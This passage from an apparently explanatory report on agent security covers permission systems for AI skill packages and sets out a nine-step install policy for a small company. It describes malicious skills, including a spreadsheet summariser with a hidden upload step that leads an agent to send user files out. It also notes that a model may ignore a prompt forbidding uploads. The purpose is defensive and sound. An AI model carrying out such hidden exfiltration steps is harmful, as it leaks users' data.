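*SkillGuard* (2026) proposes a list of permissions for each skill. Software enforces this list, combined with default rules for the workspace, whenever the agent calls a tool. *SkillScope* (2026) goes further by checking whether each action is necessary for the user's current task, since an action that suits one request can be excessive for another. This check addresses instructions that no hub can judge in advance because they are harmful only in some contexts.

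A company can get much of the benefit with ordinary tools, such as a separate user account for the agent, a container without network access, and access keys that open only one service. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because the model may ignore a prompt that forbids uploads. A blocked connection stops an upload even if the model attempts it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe the application that runs the agent as the last place where software can check an action before it happens. They base this on the structure of MCP systems, not on measured results.

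Least privilege cannot stop a package from misusing access it needs. A malicious upload client needs the user's files and a network connection, so the company can only restrict which files it can read and where it can send them. Permissions also don't help when the harm is in the agent's answer, such as a biased recommendation.

### An install policy for a small company

Consider an invented company of 25 people whose agents use 20 tool packages. It has an IT administrator and a senior developer who can spare a few hours a month. This policy would suit it:

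1. **One source.** Agents install packages only from an internal folder that the administrator controls. The administrator first lists what is already installed and puts it through the same review.
2. **Known publishers.** The person requesting a package states what it is for and links to it from the project's official site. Stars and install counts do not count as evidence.
3. **A complete scan.** The administrator scans the package with skill-vetter and Qwen3.6, with the auditing agent limited to reading and searching files. A failed or partial scan means that the package waits. If it contains scripts or downloads software, it also goes through a sandbox run.
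4. **A human reader.** The developer reads the instructions, scripts and links, even after a clean scan, and compares each action with the stated purpose. If the developer requested the package, the administrator reads it instead. Any alarm that the reader cannot explain means rejection.
5. **No outside instructions.** The administrator saves any necessary documents in the package and permits only the web addresses that the task requires.
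6. **Minimal access.** By default, an agent can read and write one working folder and has no network connection or stored passwords. Each exception names the package, the resource and the reason.
7. **A check of the whole set.** Before adding a package, the administrator looks at what it makes possible alongside the others. Agents that handle customer data or passwords run separately from those that browse the web.
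8. **Pinned versions.** The administrator records the hash of each approved package and turns off automatic updates. Once a month, the administrator looks for new versions, and any update goes through steps 3 to 7 again. A changed MCP description disables the tool until someone has reviewed it.
9. **A plan for removal.** If a package turns out to be malicious, the administrator disconnects the affected machines, deletes every copy and replaces any password the agent could reach. Removal from a hub does not do this, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users had to delete the copied Paperclip skills themselves.

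If each review takes half an hour, reviewing 20 packages and 12 updates would take about 16 hours in the first year. At skill-vetter's measured false-positive rate, scanning all 32 would produce about two false alarms.

Suppose an employee requests the spreadsheet summariser with the hidden upload step, and skill-vetter misses that step. The developer may notice in step 4 that a summary does not require sending the file anywhere. If the developer misses it too, the agent will try to upload the first spreadsheet and fail, because nobody has approved a connection for a summariser. The failed attempt will appear in the network log, giving the administrator a reason to read the package again.
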